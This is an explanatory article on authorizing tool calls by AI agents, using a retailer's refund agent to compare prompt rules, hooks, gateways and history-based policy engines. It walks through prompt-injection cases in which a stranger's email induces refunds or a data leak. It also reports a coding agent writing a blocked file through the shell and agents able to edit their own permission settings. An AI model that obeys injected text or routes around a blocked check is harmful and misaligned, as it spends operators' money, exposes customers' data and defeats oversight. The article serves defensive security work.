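# Authorization of tool calls by AI agents: design, default configurations and standards

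## How an AI agent calls a tool, and what it means to authorize the call

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and ordinary software carries them out. A chatbot gives its text to a person, who decides what to do with it, whereas an agent can search a mailbox, change a database, run a command or pay somebody by calling tools. A tool is a piece of software, such as a mail client or a payment service, with a description the model can read. A tool call is the structured request the model writes when it selects a tool. Authorization is the decision about whether each request may go ahead.

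Computer security has dealt with the question of which program may do what, and for whom, since the 1960s. Agents make the question harder. In most software, a programmer fixes the sequence of operations in advance, so someone can read the code and see which requests it can make. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) points out that an agent's sequence takes shape only while the agent runs, from natural-language text that mixes instructions with outside material. The number of things an agent can do is also growing. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, cites a count of 177,436 agent tools that developers published between November 2024 and February 2026, with a rising share that can take actions.

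For example, a retailer might run a customer-service agent with three tools. `read_mail` returns messages from the support inbox, `read_customer_record` looks up a customer's orders and payments, and `issue_refund` sends money. A support employee starts the agent in the morning and types, "Answer the messages that came in overnight."

### From the request to its effect

The agent framework, which is the software around the model, sends the employee's request to the model together with a definition of each tool. In the format described in OpenAI's *Function calling*, a definition consists of a name, a description of when to use the tool, and a schema, which is a machine-readable list of the arguments the tool takes and their types. The arguments for `issue_refund` might be an order number, an amount and an account to pay. The model receives the definition and later the results, but never the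 code behind the tool.

The model then replies with ordinary text or with a tool call, which contains the tool's name, a set of arguments, and an identifier that lets the framework match the result to the request. At this point nothing outside the model has changed. Anthropic's *How tool use works* states, "The model never runs anything on its own." The framework reads the arguments, runs the operation and sends the output back to the model along with the conversation so far. The model may then write another call, or several at once, and the loop repeats until the model produces a final answer. For the overnight inbox, that could mean one call to `read_mail`, a dozen to `read_customer_record` and two or three to `issue_refund`.

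Authorization belongs after the model writes the call and before the program runs it, but the loop doesn't include a check at that point. The sample program in OpenAI's guide compares the name in the call with the one function it supports, parses the arguments and runs the function. That is reasonable for a program that returns horoscopes, but if the same loop ran `issue_refund`, it would pay any refund specified in the model's call. OpenAI offers a strict mode that forces the arguments to fit the schema, but a refund to the wrong person can still fit the schema.

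Developers cannot always check a tool call before it runs. Anthropic runs a few tools, including web search and code execution, on its own servers, and the work is usually complete before the developer's application receives the response. A check in the application's code would then come too late, so the developer has to decide whether to allow such calls when enabling the tool.

Developers can write every tool by hand, but many tools now come ready-made through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open protocol for connecting AI applications to outside systems. Anthropic introduced it in 2024, according to the Agentic AI Foundation, an industry body. The MCP documentation calls the AI application, such as a code editor, the host, and a program that offers tools a server. The host creates one client per server to carry messages between them. The client sends a `tools/list` message to learn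 what a server offers and a `tools/call` message to invoke a tool. A local server runs on the same machine as the application, which starts it as a subprocess. Claude Desktop, Anthropic's chat application, reaches the user's files this way. A remote server runs on other computers, typically serves many clients, and receives calls over the network by HTTP. The Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) sets out optional rules, based on access tokens, for connections over HTTP, while a local server takes its credentials from the environment in which it starts. The Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) makes the host responsible for enforcing security policy and handling the user's authorization decisions. Many hosts and servers have to handle authorization correctly; in July 2026 the maintainers of the Model Context Protocol (2026) counted close to half a billion downloads a month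 of their main development kits.

### Authentication, authorization and access control

Authentication, authorization and access control are distinct, though people often confuse them. In their still-cited 1975 tutorial, *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, Saltzer and Schroeder define authentication as verifying the identity of whoever makes a request, and authorization as granting a principal access to something. Surapani and colleagues apply this distinction to agents, for which authorization means deciding whether a particular action is within policy and within what somebody actually delegated. Access control is the mechanism that expresses and enforces that decision. One common form attaches permissions to job roles, and another evaluates attributes of the requester, the object and the circumstances.

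In the retailer's case, the payment service authenticates the framework by checking its API key, a secret string that identifies the retailer's account. Authorization is the decision to allow this refund, for this order, to this account. A rule that support staff may refund up to 100 dollars without a manager would be part of the access control. Each can fail by itself. If a thief copies the key and uses it from elsewhere, authentication fails because the payment service mistakes the thief for the retailer. Authorization can fail even when the payment service identifies the retailer correctly, for example when the retailer's own framework uses the key for a refund that nobody with the authority to approve it has approved.

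A tool's presence in the model's list does not mean the agent is authorized to call it. Zhou and Zhang distinguish what an agent can invoke from what it may do, and they define three further terms. A permission covers one specific operation. A grant delegates part of the user's authority to the agent under stated conditions. An approval is an explicit confirmation, by the user or a designated reviewer, of a sensitive operation or an extension to the grant. They also observe that a permission that holds at one boundary need not hold at the next. For example, permission to read a customer's record in order to answer that customer does not imply permission to paste the record into a reply to someone else.

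### Who stands behind a call

Saltzer and Schroeder define a principal as the entity to which a system grants authorizations, and so as "the unit of accountability". Agents need a broader definition because several parties are involved in a single call. Surapani and colleagues count as a principal any entity whose authority, identity, policy obligations or accountability bears on the call, and they arrange principals in five layers.

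| Layer | Principal | Part in a tool call | In the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Human user or data subject | Source of the authority on which the other layers draw | The support employee, and the customers whose records the agent reads |
| 1 | Operator or deployer | Selects the model and tools, sets policy, supplies credentials | The retailer |
| 2 | Orchestrator agent | Interprets the task, selects tools, starts sub-agents | The customer-service agent |
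| 3 | Sub-agents | Carry out parts of the task | None yet; perhaps a helper that summarizes long threads |
| 4 | Tool endpoints | Execute the operation | The mail server, the customer database, the payment service |

The layers are a vocabulary for describing who holds authority and who passed it to whom, not an empirical finding. They need not match the layout of the network, and one person can fill more than one layer, as when a programmer who runs an agent on a laptop is both user and operator. In a well-formed system, authority narrows at each step down. For example, if the agent hands a long email thread to a helper for a summary, the helper needs the thread but not `issue_refund`.

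Three different parties may ask for the work, choose the tool call and hold the credential. The employee asked for answers to the overnight messages and never mentioned a refund. The model chose `issue_refund` and filled in the amount. The framework holds the key, which belongs to the retailer. In an ordinary back-office program, by contrast, the employee logs in, opens an order and presses a button marked "refund". The same person asks and chooses, and the program can check that person's rights at the moment of the click. When the agent makes the call, the payment service receives a genuine key and a well-formed request, but it doesn't receive the employee's identity, the task or the reason for the refund unless somebody has built the system to pass them along.

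The agent is one of the principals, but Surapani and colleagues argue that a model's output should be an input to the authorization decision and never the decision itself. They consider models unreliable judges of authority, without assuming that they are malicious. A better model would make fewer bad proposals, but it would still choose based on whatever text had reached it, some of which comes from people with no authority over the retailer's money.

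### Least privilege, complete mediation and default deny

Much of the current advice about agents restates design principles that Saltzer and Schroeder published half a century ago. One of them, least privilege, means that every program and user should work with the smallest set of privileges the job requires. This limits the damage from an accident or error and leaves fewer programs to examine when somebody misuses a privilege. It is difficult to apply to an agent because what the job requires is hard to specify. The retailer cannot know in advance which messages will call for a refund, so the agent has access to the refund tool all day. Zhou and Zhang add that an agent can often reach the same goal by several routes that need different permissions. The smallest sufficient set then depends on the model's plan, which may not exist yet when the user delegates the task.

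Complete mediation is the rule that "every access to every object must be checked for authority". It requires a dependable way of identifying the source of each request. Saltzer and Schroeder are wary of systems that save time by reusing the result of an earlier check, since the authority may have changed in the meantime. For agents, the rule means checking each call and its arguments when the call occurs. An employee who allowed an agent to make one $15 refund has not agreed to a fortieth refund, or to one of $900. The Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) gives the example of a server that assigns an identifier to each shopping basket. The server should check the caller's authorization against that identifier on every call, because knowing the identifier should not give a caller permission to add items to the basket. Such checks may not cover every effect of a call, because, as Zhou and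 Zhang note, one action by an agent may trigger effects in other services, beyond the point where the check took place. The next section covers the hooks and policy engines that perform these checks.

A related principle is to refuse every request that no rule allows. Saltzer and Schroeder call this fail-safe defaults, and engineers now usually call it default deny. It makes mistakes easier to notice. If the retailer forgets to permit a legitimate action, an employee will soon complain, whereas if it relies on a list of forbidden actions and leaves one out, the system will allow that action and the mistake may go unnoticed in normal use.

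### The confused deputy and prompt injection

These principles concern how much authority a program has and how often the system checks it, but a program with a sensible amount of authority can still use it for the wrong party. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) tells a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Users could run a compiler and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also kept statistics on its own use, so the administrators had given it permission to write files in its home directory, which also held the company's billing file. One user named the billing file as the destination for the debugging output. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission to write in that directory, and the company lost its billing information.

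On Hardy's account, the compiler's code for writing output was correct when it was written and became wrong when the administrators added the license. The compiler then had authority from two sources, the user and its own license, and no way to indicate which one it was using for a given file. Checking the file name for the word "billing" would not have helped much, because the same directory held other sensitive files. The remedy Hardy favors is a capability, an unforgeable reference that both identifies a file and carries the right to write to it. A user without a capability for the billing file could not have passed one to the compiler.

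Prompt injection is text in the material an agent reads that makes the agent follow instructions its user did not give. Surapani and colleagues treat it as a variety of the confused deputy, in which the agent acts on content from a tool endpoint, at the bottom of the layers, with the authority of the human at the top. An inbox is vulnerable because the agent has permission to read it and any stranger can add to it. Hardy's compiler treated the file name it received as a file name, but a language model receives the employee's request and the text of an email in one conversation, and may take a sentence in the email for an instruction. This is the case for treating injection as a failure of authorization, to be caught at the call, as well as a failing that better training might reduce.

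### A refund to a stranger

One of the overnight messages, with the subject line "Parcel still not here", comes from someone who has never bought anything from the retailer. After a few ordinary sentences, the sender writes that support agents must now issue the standard refund of 400 dollars to the account given in the message.

The agent calls `read_mail`, as it should, and the message text enters the conversation as a tool result. Suppose the model treats the sentence as an instruction and writes a call to `issue_refund` for 400 to the stranger's account. The framework runs the call. The payment service correctly verifies that the key is genuine, belongs to the retailer and permits refunds, and then sends the money.

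But no principal with authority over the money agreed to this payment. The employee asked for replies to customers. The retailer supplied the key to refund people who had paid, but the key doesn't contain that condition and permits refunds in general. Anyone can write to a support address, and doing so gives the sender no right to spend the retailer's money. The key shows that the request comes from the retailer's software, but not whether the retailer owes the sender 400 dollars.

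Telling the agent to ignore all requests made by email would stop the attack, but it would also stop most of the customer service, since honest customers ask for refunds by email too. A better rule, from Zhou and Zhang, is that retrieved text may inform a decision but not authorize it. The email is evidence that somebody wants money, but whether to pay depends on facts the sender does not control, such as whether a matching order exists, who paid for it and what the retailer's refund rules allow.

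Some of this can be built into the tool. OpenAI advises developers not to ask the model for arguments their code already has, mainly to reduce what the model has to do. Its example is a refund function that takes no order number because the program supplies it. If the retailer's code likewise took the destination account from the original payment, the model could not enter the stranger's account number, and this attack would fail. A real customer whose parcel did arrive could still persuade the model that it had not. The call would use a valid key and the refund would go to the right account, but the retailer would not owe it.

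## Checking each call before it runs

Fixing the destination account in the tool's code removes one way to misuse `issue_refund`. The model still determines the amount and whether to pay at all, so software has to check the call after the model writes it and before the framework runs it. The enforcement point is where that software allows or blocks the call. It acts on the policy decision, which is the result of applying the policy (the written rules) to the call.

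The decision point and the enforcement point can run in different places. A few lines of code in the retailer's framework can hold a refund while a service in another data center decides whether to allow it. The retailer can then change its rules without changing the agent. But a correct decision has no effect if the enforcement point doesn't apply it, or if the call takes a route with no enforcement point.

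### What makes a check dependable

James Anderson's 1972 planning study for the US Air Force described a reference monitor, a mechanism that checks a program's access to resources, and set three requirements for it. It must run on every access, the program it governs must be unable to alter it, and it must be small and simple enough for someone to show that it is correct.

*Ring-0 by Default* (Li, Huang et al., 2026) grades current defenses for agents by these requirements. Rules in the prompt, such as "never refund more than 500 euros", fail all three because the model may not follow them, text injected into the same input can override them, and nobody can verify in advance how a neural network will respond to them. A hook is a point at which the framework pauses and runs code chosen by the developer, in this case before each tool call. The paper grades hooks higher, as impossible to bypass,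 tamper-proof and partly verifiable.

Those grades describe the mechanism in general, but a product may apply its checks to some routes and not others. Li and colleagues tested three coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex CLI and Google's Gemini CLI, in isolated containers with the same model behind each. Gemini CLI's file tool blocked writes outside the project folder, even in the most permissive mode, but a shell command could still write there. In all five runs with a real model, the model wrote the file through the shell, four times after the file tool had blocked it. The model was given only a task, with no attacker involved. In the most permissive mode, each of the three agents could also write to its own settings file. The experiment did not establish that the program would then apply the change, but if a framework reads its permission rules from such a file, the agent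 may be able to change its own permissions.

Claude Code and Codex CLI can also have a second model decide whether to allow an action. Li and colleagues tested these monitors with five kinds of failed reply, including an empty reply, a malformed one and a dropped connection. In all ten combinations of monitor and failure, the action stayed blocked after one to three minutes of retries. One monitor approved all 30 harmless actions it was given, and the other approved 14 of 15. The monitors read the text of the action, which the agent wrote, but Li and colleagues did not test how easily an attacker could use that text to get an action approved.

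Blocking the action when the monitor breaks down is an example of failing closed, which means refusing a call when the system cannot complete the check. Default deny means refusing a call when the check works but finds no rule that allows the call. The retailer needs default deny because a developer may add a tool before anyone has written a rule for it, and it needs to fail closed because the policy service may go down. While the service is down, failing closed also prevents customers from getting refunds.

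Li and colleagues grade a sandbox, which confines a program to certain files and network addresses, as meeting all three of Anderson's requirements. It cannot replace a policy check, though, because a refund of 5,000 euros goes to the same network address as a refund of 5 euros, so the sandbox either allows both or blocks both.

### The decision as a function

Uchibeke (2026), in *Before the Tool Call*, gives a compact definition of the decision:

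`authorize(T, P, Π) → (D, L)`

T is the tool call, with its name, arguments and context. P is the agent's set of permissions, and Π is the policy. D is the decision to allow the call, deny it or escalate it to a person. L is a log entry that records the agent, tool, arguments, decision and time, with a digital signature that exposes later changes.

Uchibeke requires five things of this function. The same inputs must always give the same decision, which rules out a language model inside the evaluation. Every valid input must produce a decision. An invalid passport or a missing policy must produce a denial. No call may run without an "allow", and every decision must leave a signed entry. Most of these properties follow from Uchibeke's algorithm. The exception is the rule that no call runs without an "allow", which depends on the framework invoking the check every time. Uchibeke therefore states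 this result as conditional on trust in the framework.

Uchibeke's Open Agent Passport stores the permissions in a signed credential called a passport. It lists the agent's capabilities, such as reading files or charging a card, and limits on them, such as a maximum amount per transaction. The rules are in policy packs, one for each kind of action. The published pack for refunds requires an amount, a currency and a reason code. Its three rules refuse a refund if the amount exceeds the limit, the currency is not supported, or the reason code is not accepted. The pack also sets a minimum assurance level, which expresses how thoroughly somebody has verified who stands behind the passport. For refunds this is the third of six levels, which requires verification through GitHub.

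Suppose the retailer also sells in euros and gives its customer-service agent a passport that allows refunds of up to 500 euros per transaction. The model writes two calls to `issue_refund`, one for 900 euros and one for 450 euros. No customer or employee asked for the 450-euro refund; the model mistook a sentence in a stranger's email for an instruction. The calls go through the algorithm's fifteen lines as follows.

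| Lines | Condition for going on | Otherwise | 900 euros | 450 euros |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | The passport is active | Deny | Goes on | Goes on |
| 3–4 | The passport lists the capability that the call needs | Deny: unknown capability | Goes on | Goes on |
| 5–7 | A policy pack exists for that capability | Deny: fail closed | Goes on | Goes on |
| 8–9 | The passport reaches the pack's assurance level | Deny: insufficient assurance | Goes on | Goes on |
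| 10–12 | No ground for refusal in the pack applies | Deny, with that rule's code | **Denied**: over the limit | Goes on |
| 13–14 | The passport does not require approval | Escalate to a person | Not reached | Goes on |
| 15 | None | None | Not reached | **Allowed** |

Lines 3 and 4 implement default deny, so the agent cannot use a capability that the passport omits, whatever the model outputs. A call with missing or malformed fields is also denied.

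The algorithm applies the rules before it considers human approval, so the 900-euro refund has already been denied by line 12 and never reaches a manager who might have had good reason to grant it. In Uchibeke's version, line 13 reads a single setting in the passport's limits, so either every call that passes the rules goes to a person or none does. The reference implementation does not yet escalate calls and leaves human approval to the application.

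A denial returns a code and an explanation, which the framework can turn into a useful message for the user. In Uchibeke's example, the explanation gives the amount and the limit it exceeded. Anyone who sees the limit can keep the next request within it, so the framework should report the refusal without the limit.

### The refund that fits the rules

The 450-euro refund passes because the pack's three rules check only the contents of the call. The amount is under the limit, the currency is supported, and the model picked the reason code, "lost parcel", from the accepted list. No rule checks whether a parcel was lost, or refers to an order, a buyer or the employee's request.

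The retailer could add such a rule, but it would need support from the framework. Uchibeke restricts rules to comparing numbers and testing whether a value is in a list, with no loops and no lookups of outside data. This keeps the evaluation short (a pack typically has three to eight rules), guarantees that it ends, and lets a person read the policy and predict what it will do, which meets most of Anderson's third requirement. But because a rule cannot query the order database, the retailer's own code would have to find the order, calculate how much of it is still refundable, and pass that figure to the policy engine with the call. A rule could then deny any refund above that amount, and a refund with no order would also fail.

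The figure must come from the retailer's code, because if the model supplies it, the rule only compares two of the model's own numbers. Even with a correct figure, the rule would not catch a false claim about a real order. Uchibeke says the passport does not defend against unintended effects of permitted actions. Each call is also checked separately, so two refunds of 450 euros pass where one of 900 fails. Preventing this requires rules that cover several calls.

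### What the Vault experiment measured

Uchibeke's company, APort, runs a public contest called Vault, in which players try to talk an AI banking agent into transfers it should not make. A language model handles the conversation, and the passport's policy engine decides whether to allow each transfer. By March 2026 the contest had produced 4,437 decisions in 1,151 sessions, including 2,419 denials.

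The contest has five tiers. In the easiest, the policy accepts any recipient and sets high limits, and players succeeded in 588 of 788 attempts (74.6%). In the hardest, which uses the same system, they succeeded in none of 879 attempts, and nobody claimed the $5,000 prize.

The contrast is less informative than it looks, because the passport in the hardest tier listed no capabilities and had a limit of zero dollars. The algorithm denies every transfer under such a passport at line 4, so the result of zero was predictable before anyone played. The tier does confirm that the engine worked in practice. It made 1,911 decisions there, many of them on calls that players had coaxed out of the model, and let no call through. The 74.6% mostly measures the model. In the easiest tier, the model declined to write a transfer in 202 attempts, while the policy engine stopped 5 of the 586 calls that reached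 it.

The experiment therefore compares a policy that allows almost everything with one that allows nothing. The retailer needs a policy between the two, and would want to know how many bad refunds it lets through and how many good ones it blocks. The three middle tiers are closer to such a policy. By subtraction, they account for 1,940 decisions, about 500 of them denials, but Uchibeke gives no success rates for them. The contest also doesn't include honest customers, so it doesn't measure how much the policies hinder legitimate use.

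The two tiers also had different, though comparable, players. Players chose which tier to attempt, and the hardest one attracted more persistent attackers. This probably strengthens the evidence for the policy, since the more determined group got nothing, but without random assignment the gap between the two rates does not isolate the policy's effect. Uchibeke adds that players tended to use persuasion rather than technical attacks on the protocol, and that the contest covers only banking. Uchibeke also discloses having founded the company that develops the system. The specification and code are open, but the contest data had yet to be released when the paper appeared.

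In tests of 1,000 requests per configuration, APort's cloud service took a median of 53 milliseconds to decide whether to allow a call, excluding network time between the framework and the service. Evaluating the policy took about 15 milliseconds, and looking up the passport and signing the decision took most of the rest. Running the check locally avoided the network delay but took 174 milliseconds, because the implementation started a separate Python process for each check. Uchibeke estimates that a tool usually takes between 200 milliseconds and several seconds to run, so either delay is tolerable for a refund.

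### A hook inside the framework

The nearest place for the check is inside the program that runs the tools. *Agentao* (Jin, Jiao and Tong, 2026) describes a framework built this way, which runs on the user's own machine and can be embedded in other applications. The framework marks each proposed call as "allow", "prompt" or "deny", and on "prompt" the application asks for confirmation.

Agentao first refuses anything on a fixed list of unsafe actions, and then, in read-only mode, any tool that can change something. It then applies prohibitions specific to the current run, followed by the host application's rules and the current permission mode's rules. Among the host's rules, Agentao follows the first match, so a broad permission overrides a narrow prohibition listed below it.

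If no rule matches, Agentao allows the call unless the tool's own description marks it as needing confirmation. It refuses tools it has no record of. But if the retailer registers `issue_refund`, forgets the confirmation mark and writes no rule, and no rule of the current mode applies, the refund runs. The Open Agent Passport would refuse the same call because no listed capability covers it. Saltzer and Schroeder's argument for default deny applies here, since nobody at the retailer will notice the omission until money goes missing.

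An example from Jin and colleagues shows how a rule can leave the decision with the model. The rule lets a support agent send a reply to a customer without review if the confidence value in the call is at least 0.9. The model proposes that value as one of the call's arguments, so an email that causes the model to write the reply may also cause it to write 0.95.

A check in the framework can use information about the session, such as the permission mode, and needs no network connection. But the retailer has to trust the host application, the framework and the operating system, all of which Jin and colleagues assume to be sound. They report no measurements of how well the enforcement works or how much it slows the agent down.

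Some actions can bypass a hook even when the framework is sound. The agent may use another tool with the same powers and a weaker check, as in the Gemini CLI experiment. When Agentao denies a call, it sends the model a message telling it not to attempt the action by other means, which is sensible but is still only a rule in the prompt. An approved call may also start another program. Uchibeke cites guidance from the chipmaker NVIDIA warning that an application can't monitor what happens once it passes control to a subprocess, so a hook that approves a script can't control what the script does later. Nor can a hook check tools that run on a model provider's servers, like Anthropic's web search. Finally, the hook may not cover everything that runs locally. Uchibeke lists five frameworks in which the passport works in production, including the code editor Cursor, where the hook is called `beforeShellExecution`,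 a name that suggests it covers only shell commands.

An enforcement point also has to verify that the model wrote the call it is checking. Disclosures in July and August 2026 described frameworks from Amazon Web Services (AWS), Google and the web-software company Vercel that could run tools without verifying this. AWS's *CVE-2026-18830* (2026) covers the AWS case, and two entries in the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) cover the others, *CVE-2026-18236 Detail* (2026) for Google and *CVE-2026-64650 Detail* for Vercel.

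### A gateway in front of the tools

A gateway is a server between the agent and its tools that forwards only the calls that pass a check. AWS's *AGENTSEC02-BP01 Implement tool authorization* recommends a gateway to customers who build agents on Amazon's cloud, because instructions in a prompt can be manipulated. In Amazon's design, a separate rules engine decides whether to allow each call, using policies written in a language called Cedar, and the gateway enforces the decision.

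Cedar resolves conflicts between policies differently from Agentao. A policy that forbids a call always overrides one that permits it, whatever their order, and the gateway refuses any call that no policy permits. Policies can refer to the call's arguments, the time of day, and facts about the user that an identity provider has put in an access token, such as a job role. The retailer could permit support staff to refund up to 500 euros and forbid all refunds outside business hours. The gateway would then refuse a 450-euro refund at midnight, and adding more permissions could not accidentally allow it.

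Much of a gateway's strength comes from holding the credentials. If only the gateway stores the key to the payment service, a framework that skips the check cannot make a payment. The retailer therefore doesn't have to trust the framework to invoke the check for that tool, but it does have to trust the gateway, the identity provider that issues the tokens, and whoever writes the policies.

An agent can still bypass the gateway if it has another route to the payment service, such as a shell on its machine. A copy of the payment key in a configuration file is enough to let it call the service directly, without any of the gateway's checks. Even calls that go through the gateway may not be blocked. AWS offers a mode that only records what the policies would have decided, so that customers can try them on live traffic before turning on enforcement. If a customer never turns it on, refunds that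 the policies would have refused are still paid.

### A separate host the agent cannot alter

If a gateway runs on the same machine as the agent, or in a cloud account that the agent can administer, a coding agent with an administrator's credentials could presumably rewrite the policy that governs it. *aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, 2026) prevents this by putting the policy, the keys and the log on a host for which the agent has no credentials. The agent can send requests to that host and receive answers, but it cannot read or change the policy.

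For each call, aiAuthZ checks whether the user's role may use the tool, then whether the arguments are acceptable (file paths, web addresses, recipients and amount of data), and then whether the tool has exceeded its rate limit. Kodathala's default configuration blocks any tool that the policy doesn't mention. The system also ties each call to a person. Every user message is signed with that user's secret key, and a tool call must cite the latest verified message in the session. Someone who poses as the owner in an email can't produce the owner's signature.

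Moving the check to another host does not by itself force calls to go through it. Kodathala tried the gateway with two agent frameworks whose built-in shell, file and web tools were still switched on. The model used those tools to carry out the sensitive action without calling the gateway. Even when a call does reach the gateway, aiAuthZ by default only returns a verdict, which the framework has to enforce.

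Kodathala offers three remedies, in increasing order of strength. First, a program can scan the framework's configuration and report an error if built-in tools overlap with the gateway's. Second, the operator can put the agent on a network whose only exit is the gateway, with no access to the host's files. Third, the gateway can keep all the secrets and, only after a call is approved, insert the secret and carry out the call itself. Under the third remedy, a shell command on the retailer's agent machine could still contact the payment service, but it would have no key to use there. The command could also still damage anything on the machine that can be accessed without a key, which is a reason to combine the remedies.

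The evaluation has the same weakness as Vault's, and Kodathala acknowledges it more openly. Across 15 models and eight attack scenarios, the models that completed the test refused between 38% and 100% of attacks. With the gateway in place, no attack reached a tool. That outcome was certain in advance, because the policy reserved the dangerous tools for the owner and the test identified the caller as someone else. Kodathala makes the narrower claim that the protection no longer varies with the choice of model.

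A comparison with other designs shows more of what the signatures add. Of nine scenarios from a published collection of agent failures, aiAuthZ blocked all nine and a policy in the style of the Open Agent Passport blocked four. In the other five, an impostor used a tool that the owner legitimately needs. A policy that looks only at the action must let both of them use the tool or neither. Kodathala reimplemented the Open Agent Passport's policy logic instead of running the original software, and describes the result as a test of components, not a ranking of products.

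Kodathala also measured the effect on honest users, which Uchibeke did not. On the banking tasks of AgentDojo, a public benchmark for prompt injection, the policy allowed payments only to known payees. It stopped all seven calls that the attacks induced two models to write. However, no attack had succeeded against either model even without the gateway, and the share of ordinary tasks completed fell from 100% to 80% for both because the list blocked a legitimate first payment to a new payee. A retailer whose customers are often new could not use such a strict list for refunds unless its own systems updated it from orders.

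In this arrangement, the retailer must trust the separate host, its master encryption key and the secrecy of each user's signing key. An intruder who takes over the host defeats the design. For each decision, the gateway took at most 0.03 milliseconds to do what Kodathala describes as evaluating the policy and writing two encrypted database entries. The Open Agent Passport's 53 milliseconds also covers looking up the passport and signing the decision. Neither figure includes network travel time between machines.

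The 450-euro refund gets through here too. The employee signs the morning's request, and the stranger's unsigned email arrives as material for the agent to read. The session therefore still belongs to the employee, whose role includes refunds. Kodathala notes that only the limits on arguments and rates restrain an injection that acts under the user's own authority, and 450 euros is under the limit.

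## Rules that cover several calls and the data passing between them

Suppose a stranger sends ten emails overnight from ten addresses, each asking for a refund, and the model answers each with a call to `issue_refund` for 450 euros. A policy that checks each call separately allows all ten because each refund is under the limit of 500 euros, and the retailer loses 4,500 euros. A daily cap of 2,000 euros would stop the fifth refund, which would raise the total from 1,800 to 2,250 euros.

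Information can leak in a similar way. Suppose the agent also has a tool called `send_reply`. A stranger emails, gives the name of a real customer and asks which address the last parcel went to. The agent looks the customer up with `read_customer_record`, then uses `send_reply` to send the stranger the customer's home address. Both calls are routine and the support desk needs them, so the retailer can't forbid either one outright. It has to forbid the second call because of the first.

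Allowed calls can also cause harm in combination without an attacker. In *VIGIL*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran agents with published skills, which are packages of instructions and scripts that an agent can load. One workflow from NVIDIA set no limit on retries, and the agent kept resubmitting jobs to a GPU cluster after evaluations failed. NVIDIA acknowledged the problem as a real cost concern.

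### Keeping a running total

To enforce the daily cap, the retailer needs a record that outlasts any single call and that every agent shares. The check can be written as

`spent + reserved + amount ≤ 2,000`

where `spent` is the total of today's completed refunds and `reserved` is the total of refunds that the system has approved but not yet confirmed. Without the second term, two agents could overspend together. If the retailer has already refunded 1,350 euros, both agents see 650 euros left, both pay 450, and the total reaches 2,250. Zhou and Zhang therefore require the system to check the remaining allowance and reserve part of it in one indivisible step.

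Timeouts make this harder because if the payment service doesn't answer, the refund may or may not have gone through. Releasing the reservation could let the agents exceed the cap, while holding it indefinitely could block an honest customer's refund. Ordinary payment software attaches an identifier to each request so that the service can recognize a repeat. But Zhou and Zhang point out that an agent may respond to a timeout by making a new plan. It might change the amount, split the refund in two or use another tool, and then the identifiers no longer match.

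If every refund goes through this counter, the agents can't pay out more than 2,000 euros in a day. But the cap doesn't separate good refunds from bad ones. Four fraudulent refunds can still go out, and the fifth customer then has to wait even if the retailer owes them money. Zhou and Zhang describe two systems that keep such budgets, ToolFence and Bounded Agents. The guarantee for Bounded Agents assumes that the system admits actions one at a time. Cumulative limits remain rare. In their review, Surapani and colleagues list them among the main unresolved gaps, and no standard yet defines one.

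### Rules over the history of calls

More general systems keep the whole history, rather than a single total, and let rules refer to any part of it. *Policy Compiler for Secure Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) describes one such system, PCAS, which stores the history as a graph. Each message, tool call and result is a node, and arrows lead from each event to the later events it informed. When the agent proposes an action, the monitor follows the arrows backward and collects everything the action depends on, including events that involved other agents. It then evaluates rules written in Datalog, a logic language that can follow chains of any length and still finish in a predictable time. The action runs only if some rule allows it and no rule forbids it. Otherwise the monitor returns an explanation, and the agent can try something else.

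One of the published rules blocks email to outsiders once the agent has read both an untrusted file and a sensitive one. Palumbo and colleagues tested the rule on GPT-4.1-mini, a small model, by planting an instruction to send secret merger plans to an outside address. The model sent the plans in all five trials when the only safeguard was a warning in the prompt, and in none when the rule was in place. It still completed a harmless task every time under the rule.

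That rule would stop the leak of the home address, since the stranger's email is untrusted and the record is sensitive. But it would also stop nearly every useful reply, because an honest customer's email is equally untrusted and the reply also goes to an outsider. The test missed this problem because its harmless task was an email to a colleague. The retailer needs a narrower rule, under which a reply that draws on a customer's record may go only to the address in that record. PCAS can express such rules. For a test with a simulated shop, Palumbo and colleagues wrote one that took the original payment method from an earlier order lookup and blocked changes that used any other method. The monitor must therefore read the contents of results as well as the names of the tools.

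The best-known result for PCAS is a rise in policy compliance from 48% to 93%, though these figures measure how often agents completed tasks correctly. Palumbo and colleagues used six customer-service tasks, three for an airline and three for a shop, and chose each because it tends to provoke a particular violation. Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro each attempted every task five times with the policy in the prompt and five times with PCAS enforcing it. The agents passed 43 of 90 trials with the policy in the prompt and 84 of 90 with PCAS. No forbidden action ran under PCAS, which the design guarantees, and Palumbo and colleagues attribute the six remaining failures to the model's reasoning.

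Because the tasks were chosen to provoke violations, the 48% figure does not estimate how often agents break rules in ordinary work. GPT-5.2 accounted for all six failures under PCAS, and on the flight-booking task it passed two of five trials, down from four without PCAS. Five trials are too few to tell whether enforcement caused that drop. It may have done so because the agents under PCAS no longer had the policy text in their prompts and learned of a rule only when they broke it. Enforcement added about 20% to the average running time, mostly because agents had to retry blocked actions.

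The guarantee also depends on how the system establishes facts. The airline does not allow cancellation for an accidental booking, but simulated customers who gave that reason first and an acceptable one later often persuaded the unprotected agents to cancel. PCAS blocked those cancellations because a helper function extracted the reason from the whole conversation. The rule cannot catch a customer who gives a false but acceptable reason from the start, because the history then contains no unacceptable reason.

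SEAgent, described in *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026), uses a simpler graph. Someone first labels each tool, for example by whether it returns personal data and how sensitive its operation is. A policy then specifies a path through the graph and the labels that make the path forbidden. One published policy denies any path to `send_email` from a tool that returns highly sensitive personal data. In the retailer's system, this would stop the leak but also prevent the agent from telling customers about their own orders, unless the retailer added an exception.

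Ji and colleagues report that SEAgent stopped every attack in their benchmarks and that agents completed about as many tasks with it as without it. Two design choices would limit its usefulness to the retailer. SEAgent allows any call that matches no policy, so it lacks default deny. It also clears the graph after each user request and restores only the entries that a model selects as relevant to the next request. This reduces false alarms, but it means the retailer can't use the graph as a record of the day's refunds.

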